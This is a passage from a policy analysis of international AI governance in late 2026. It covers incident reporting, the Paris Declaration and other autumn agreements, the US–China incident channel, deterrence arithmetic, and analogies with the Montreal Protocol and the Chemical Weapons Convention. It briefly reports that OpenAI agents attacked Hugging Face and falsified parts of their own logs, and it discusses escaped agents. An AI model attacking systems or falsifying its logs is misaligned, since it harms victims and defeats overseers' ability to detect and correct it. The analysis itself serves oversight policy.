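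### Incidents that nobody reports

None of these technical methods would reliably reveal a hidden incident. An agent that breaks into a database may use only a few chips for a few minutes, for work that looks like any other. The best sources are people who know about the incident. Scher and Thiergart recommend guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and interviewing staff on neutral ground.

Large projects are harder to keep secret than small ones. Suppose everyone who knows of a violation has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 300 people work on a secret training run, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one will report it within a year. If only ten people know of an incident, the chance is under 10 percent.

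Developers could send an outside body a fingerprint of their logs every day, which would make any later change to the logs detectable. But the fingerprint would not show whether the logs were complete or accurate when it was taken, and in the July attack OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own logs.

Incidents that reach other organisations leave evidence the developer doesn't control. Inspectors could ask victims for traces of unexplained attacks and compare them with what each developer reported. If an agent never leaves its developer's network, there may be no outside victim to ask.

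## What governments have agreed, and what would make them comply

Inspectors need promises to check, and their findings matter only if breaking a promise has consequences. Between 21 September and 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies made four sets of promises about AI. Some are fairly specific, but none includes a penalty for breaking it.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

| Agreement | Who made it | Firmest promise | What it leaves open |
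|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, and the president of the European Commission | None, since the signatories mostly ask others to act | Which capabilities would cause states to meet |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 25 September | The two governments | To hold talks and open the channel | What an incident is, and what follows an alert |
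| White House Accord, 29 September | Six companies | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | What happens to a company that falls short |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Nine states and nine companies | Shutdown mechanisms, disclosure of known risks, and channels for whistleblowers | Which risks are too great to accept |

The President of Finland published the Call, whose signatories want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They describe this testing as "mandatory", but only a legislature or regulator can require it. Most of the signatories lead governments that could propose such a law at home, but none promised to do so.

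The Paris Declaration contains real commitments, but they weaken as they get closer to joint action by states. In the text on Government.nl, developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to shutdown mechanisms that work during training and internal use, a commitment that would have covered the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July. Policymakers commit to offer whistleblowers a confidential way to raise concerns. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They also recognise that laws should establish who is responsible when large-scale damage crosses a border, but don't propose how.

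The White House Accord covers developers in the country that produces most frontier models, which neither the Call nor any foreign law can easily do. But its only parties are those developers and their own government.

The UN has created two bodies with a much wider membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts summarise the evidence each year, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups. Neither deals with military AI, and the panel may inform policy but not prescribe it. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel could still, without an American vote, draft the common definition of an incident that its co-chair Yoshua Bengio has asked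 for.

### Who has signed

Counts of the Paris signatories differ. The Dutch government lists nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). Stanciuc counted six countries, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, adding the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Dutch list is better evidence because the Netherlands is a signatory. The text also has two names, because the French presidency (Élysée) published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

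Five countries signed both the Call and the Paris Declaration, so 24 have signed at least one of them. The Call is still open for endorsement, so that number may have grown. Companies from France, the United States and China appeared on Sexton's list of frontier models in May. Of these three countries, only France signed either text, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris discussion by video. Google and Meta did not sign in Paris either.

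The 24 countries are therefore mostly places where an AI incident would do harm, and rarely places where anyone could stop the model.

### Whether the US–China channel works

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. In May 2026 the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Negotiators then discussed AI during trade talks in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

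Days later, China and the US agreed to set up an incident channel. They also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The next session of the AI dialogue was due by November.

It is doubtful whether that session took place. In a speech on 10 November, which appears in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. The presidents met on 19 November. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column on what the two governments should discuss next, still described the dialogue as set for November. By early December neither government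 appeared to have announced that the dialogue had taken place.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military AI decisions, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target during a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second, and without a published text nobody can tell which rule the presidents accepted. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety, but no official text seems to be public.

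The term "incident" remains undefined, and it is just as unclear how the channel would work. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) added that no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Officials may have settled these points privately.

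People have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to set up on 20 June 1963 and opened 71 days later. Operators then tested it every hour. By 5 December 2026, 71 days had also passed since the US–China agreement, with no public sign of a test. Even a working line may go unanswered, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

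### What governments and companies want

At the UN Security Council's meeting on 23 September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a "new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He instead offered allies a share in the technology's benefits. In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Stan reports that the US government has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

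This position has serious arguments behind it. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty, so signing one would mainly give other countries a say in how it does so. Bessent also argues that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A strong American law would do more for safety than a weak treaty, since it would cover most frontier models. But Congress has not passed one, and a domestic law would not entitle foreign governments to be told about an incident.

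China prefers to work through the UN, where the United States and its allies can't exclude it. In July 2025 its premier also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. At the Security Council, Ambassador Fu Cong warned against a technological "clique" that would force countries to take sides, and urged governments to promote open-source models. In Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to address security risks together and keep AI under human control.

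Chinese commentary has gone into more detail. In 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster set out what the November dialogue should settle:

- what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
- which incidents each side must report, how fast and with what information
- what should happen if a side fails to report
- how to involve more countries.

The US government has publicly offered nothing as demanding. But the list is not an official proposal, and China's position has its own difficulties. China promotes open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, also argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential weights.

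The countries that signed the Call have the most to gain from an international institution, because they can regulate companies that sell to them but can't inspect a laboratory in California or Hangzhou. Other governments share this interest. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Council that AI companies' warnings were right, and that the United Kingdom would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027.

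Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked the Council for safeguards, and for assurance that no single company or country would end up with all the power. Both companies accepted specific duties in Paris. A sceptic could still say that such appeals carry little risk for them while Washington refuses to act, and that expensive rules would burden smaller rivals most. The best evidence of their sincerity will be whether they promptly report their next serious incident when no law requires it.

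CeSIA is right to complain that the Paris text has no means of enforcement, although the group helps run the campaign for red lines and was likely to want a stronger text. Stronger terms might have attracted fewer signatures, but the two most important governments did not sign even this version.

### How far this is from agreed red lines

Less than four weeks remain before the end-of-2026 deadline in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and governments have not agreed on a list of limits or on how to verify or enforce them.

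The declaration signed in Paris mentions cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, three of the domains in the campaign's workshops. But it treats these as risks to measure and reduce, and does not forbid anything. A developer could find that its model gives substantial help with a biological weapon, publish the non-sensitive part of the result, add some safeguards and release the model without clearly breaking the declaration.

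The understanding on military decisions is the closest thing to a new red line. It involves the two most important states, but neither has published a text, and an outsider could hardly check whether a person or a program chose a target.

Governments have delayed despite calls to act. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argued in September that the companies' own warnings demand urgent legal work between states. Lawyers can draft an agreement quickly, but governments also need a reason to comply with it.

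### When it pays to cheat

In the simplest model, a state keeps its promise if

**gain from cheating < chance of detection × cost of being caught**

Suppose a state would gain 10 units of whatever it values by cheating, and lose 50 if caught. To deter it, the chance of detection must be above 10/50, or 20 percent. At 15 percent the expected loss is only 7.5 units, so a state that considers only these gains and losses will cheat.

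Detection doesn't have to be very likely in any one year if the violation takes a long time. A secret project that runs for five years with a 5 percent chance of exposure each year has about a 23 percent chance of exposure overall. Hiding an incident is quicker and involves fewer people, so exposure is less likely. If the total chance of exposure is only 5 percent, the loss from being caught must be more than 20 times the gain to deter concealment.

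Deterrence also depends on whether other states punish the violations they learn about. If inspectors catch 60 percent of violations but other states punish only a quarter of those, a cheat faces a 15 percent chance of punishment, which is too low to deter it in this example. Inspectors exposed North Korea's false declaration within months, and the country still got its bomb. A government may therefore improve compliance more by making its threats credible than by paying for more inspectors.

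The model leaves out the fear of falling behind. Suppose a state would lose 40 if it kept its promise while its rival secretly cheated, and could avoid that loss by cheating too. If it puts the chance of the rival cheating at one in ten, its benefit from cheating rises from 10 to 14, and the chance of detection must exceed 28 percent to deter it. If it puts the chance at one in two, the benefit is 30 and detection must exceed 60 percent. If it is certain the rival will cheat, the benefit is 50, and even perfect detection gives it no reason to comply. Inspections therefore deter each state from cheating and also reassure it about the other.

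Domestic politics also affects whether governments comply. A president who faces an election next year may care much more about losing a lead in AI than about sanctions that would arrive under a successor. But writing a promise into national law gives courts, journalists and opposition parties grounds to object if the government breaks it.

Companies decide for themselves whether to comply, and their governments may not know what the companies are doing. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue. With a one in five chance of paying that, the expected fine is €300 million, or about two days' revenue. If breaking the rule let the company release a profitable model a month earlier, the fine alone would not deter it. A treaty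 that penalises states would have no effect on such a company unless its government put pressure on it in turn.

### The Montreal Protocol's closed market

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows how a treaty can make it expensive for countries to stay out. From 1990, members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later also products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Members could exempt a country that proved it was meeting the limits, so it was possible to avoid the restrictions without joining.

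Each new member made the restriction stronger. For example, a country might earn 100 a year from exporting refrigerators and have to pay 30 a year to use other chemicals. It would stay out if members bought a tenth of its exports, because it would lose only 10 a year, but it would join if they bought half, because it would lose 50. Once it joined, the remaining non-members would lose access to a larger market by staying out.

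Members also made joining cheaper for developing countries by giving them ten extra years to meet the limits and agreeing in 1990 on a fund to help pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had joined.

The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because of its trade limits, but it also helped that few companies made CFCs, the largest of them could sell substitutes, and the United States wanted the treaty. AI resembles that case only in having few producers.

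The Montreal Protocol has also remained effective despite serious cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell again. Other countries could detect the cheating without inspecting factories because the gas drifted across borders to their monitoring stations. Training an AI model in secret releases nothing that neighbouring countries could sample in this way.

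### The inspection that nobody requests

On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state can't refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

In almost thirty years no member has used this right, although several have accused others of keeping or using chemical weapons. The British government blamed Russia for the nerve agent poisonings in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. It invited the convention's experts to take samples in England but didn't demand an inspection in Russia.

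A state has several reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection of another state. The accused may remove the evidence before inspectors arrive, and a search that finds nothing makes the accuser look foolish. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned of the site, and the accused can demand an inspection in return.

An unused right to demand inspections may still deter some cheating, but not much if states expect it to stay unused. If there is a 5 percent chance that anyone will demand an inspection, and an 80 percent chance that inspectors would then find the evidence, the chance of detection is 4 percent. If a state would gain 10 units by cheating, its loss from being caught would have to exceed 250 units to deter it.

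The convention's routine inspections worked much better because they didn't require one country to accuse another. Inspectors verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, the last of them in 2023. Inspectors under an AI agreement could likewise choose sites at random. If they visited 12 of 40 registered data centres each year, and a visit exposed cheating four times in five, a cheating site would have a 24 percent chance of being caught each year. That satisfies the condition in the first example, but only for registered sites.

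The timetable of a challenge inspection would also have to change. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice and may delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country, which adds up to five days. Inspectors can watch the gates of a chemical plant during that time, but watching the gates would not stop an engineer from deleting a server's logs in minutes. The duty to preserve records therefore has to begin before anyone requests an inspection.

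### Markets and chips as levers

Countries that buy AI services could follow the Montreal Protocol's example by admitting only models from developers that report incidents and answer requests for evidence. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada together make up roughly a quarter of the world economy, a market no frontier developer would want to lose. Countries have long used access to their air routes as similar leverage.

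However, a ban would also hurt the countries that impose it. Their businesses rely on American models and, unlike refrigerator buyers in 1990, may not find a substitute of the same quality. The United States could retaliate, as Trump threatened to in August 2025 against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Customs officers also can't stop downloads, and the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never for sale.

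Buyers would do better to demand something that costs developers little. If answering a foreign government's request within 24 hours costs a company 1 unit and losing customers would cost it 50, a 2 percent chance of being caught is enough to make complying worthwhile. Governments could start with contracts they control directly, such as those for hospitals and ministries. This would help with incident reports, but it would not stop a company from training a forbidden model. The countries that signed in Paris could do it without American consent.

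Chips are a more concentrated lever, but the United States already uses them for another purpose. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the large disputes the presidents left unresolved. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new limits could strain the two countries' truce.

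These limits weaken chips as a means of enforcing a safety agreement. Withholding chips penalises a state for cheating only if it could get them by complying. If China can't buy the best chips either way, the 'penalty' gives it no reason to comply. Washington could promise chips in return for inspections, but that would mean giving up some of the lead it regards as its best defence. China may also lose interest in the offer. Bessent said it was ordering few of the H200 chips it could still buy with licences because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was many years behind.

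Control over the supply of chips gives more leverage over other countries. The United Arab Emirates, which signed the Call, is building very large data centres with American chips. A seller could require such customers to register their chips and accept inspectors, and they would have a strong reason to agree.

American developers depend on processors from Taiwan and on lithography machines from the Netherlands, which signed both the Call and the Paris Declaration. Either government could in theory also put pressure on the United States by restricting these exports, but both are unlikely to try because they rely on American military protection and the Dutch machines contain American parts.

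No outside pressure therefore looks strong enough to force the United States or China into an agreement it firmly opposes. Each would join only if it feared AI accidents, whether the other's or its own, more than it valued complete freedom of action.

### Waiting for a crisis or starting small

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that this will happen in ordinary times. They argue that the United States and China put national advantage first, smaller powers fear missing the economic benefits, and international bodies lack technical staff and power. They think better summits can't fix this, and that rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging, shortens the time for decisions, and weakens those who would normally block them.

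There is good historical evidence that crises lead governments to act. Governments adopted the two nuclear accident conventions within five months of the Chernobyl disaster. The G20 created the Financial Stability Board within seven months of the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008. Wilkinson and colleagues also cite the WannaCry attack of 2017, in which malicious software locked computers around the world. The attack led countries to strengthen their cybersecurity authorities.

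But crises don't reliably produce good rules. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet the changes to the health regulations took more than four years and left out the early alert that some states wanted. The Option Space, a blog that compares such cases, argues that even severe incidents may produce poor responses unless five conditions are in place beforehand.

The fast cases built on earlier work. The IAEA had published guidelines on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985, so diplomats had texts to work from after Chernobyl. The Financial Stability Board grew out of a smaller forum that had existed since 1999. Wilkinson and colleagues also conclude that preparation matters. They want governments to draft treaties with red lines in advance, give national AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis, and build private channels between diplomats and between experts.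 Chatham House would leave the hardest questions, including enforcement and limits on sovereignty, until governments approve the treaty and bring it into force.

That makes drafting easier, but a crisis may be a bad time to settle what was left out. If an American hospital system failed and officials suspected a Chinese model, Washington would be more likely to impose sanctions than to discuss how the two countries should share the burden of inspections. The suspicion might be wrong, since Hugging Face needed days to learn whose agents had attacked it. Some AI disasters might be irreversible, and a harm that builds slowly may never cause a crisis.

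The attack on Hugging Face is a small test of the argument, because it came four months after the paper. It killed nobody, yet all four of the autumn agreements followed within four months of OpenAI's announcement that its models were responsible. Other pressures also contributed, including the companies' own warnings. But the sequence suggests that a moderate incident can be enough to produce voluntary promises and an official channel between rivals. No binding limit on anyone followed, as Wilkinson and colleagues would have predicted.

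The case for starting now is therefore strongest for measures that each side would want to follow even without a penalty for breaking them. For example, a warning about a runaway agent helps the country that receives it, while the sender gets help stopping the agent and avoids being mistaken for an attacker. A September article by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) is titled *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, and governments can form such a habit only before they need it.

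One risk of a narrow start is that leaders who have announced a channel can tell voters they have dealt with the problem, and the pressure for anything stronger may fade. Publishing the details would make that harder, because outsiders could see whether the channel worked. The two governments could name the offices that answer calls, list a few incidents that always require one, such as an agent that has escaped and is still running, and report how often they test the line. All of this would fit on a single page, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
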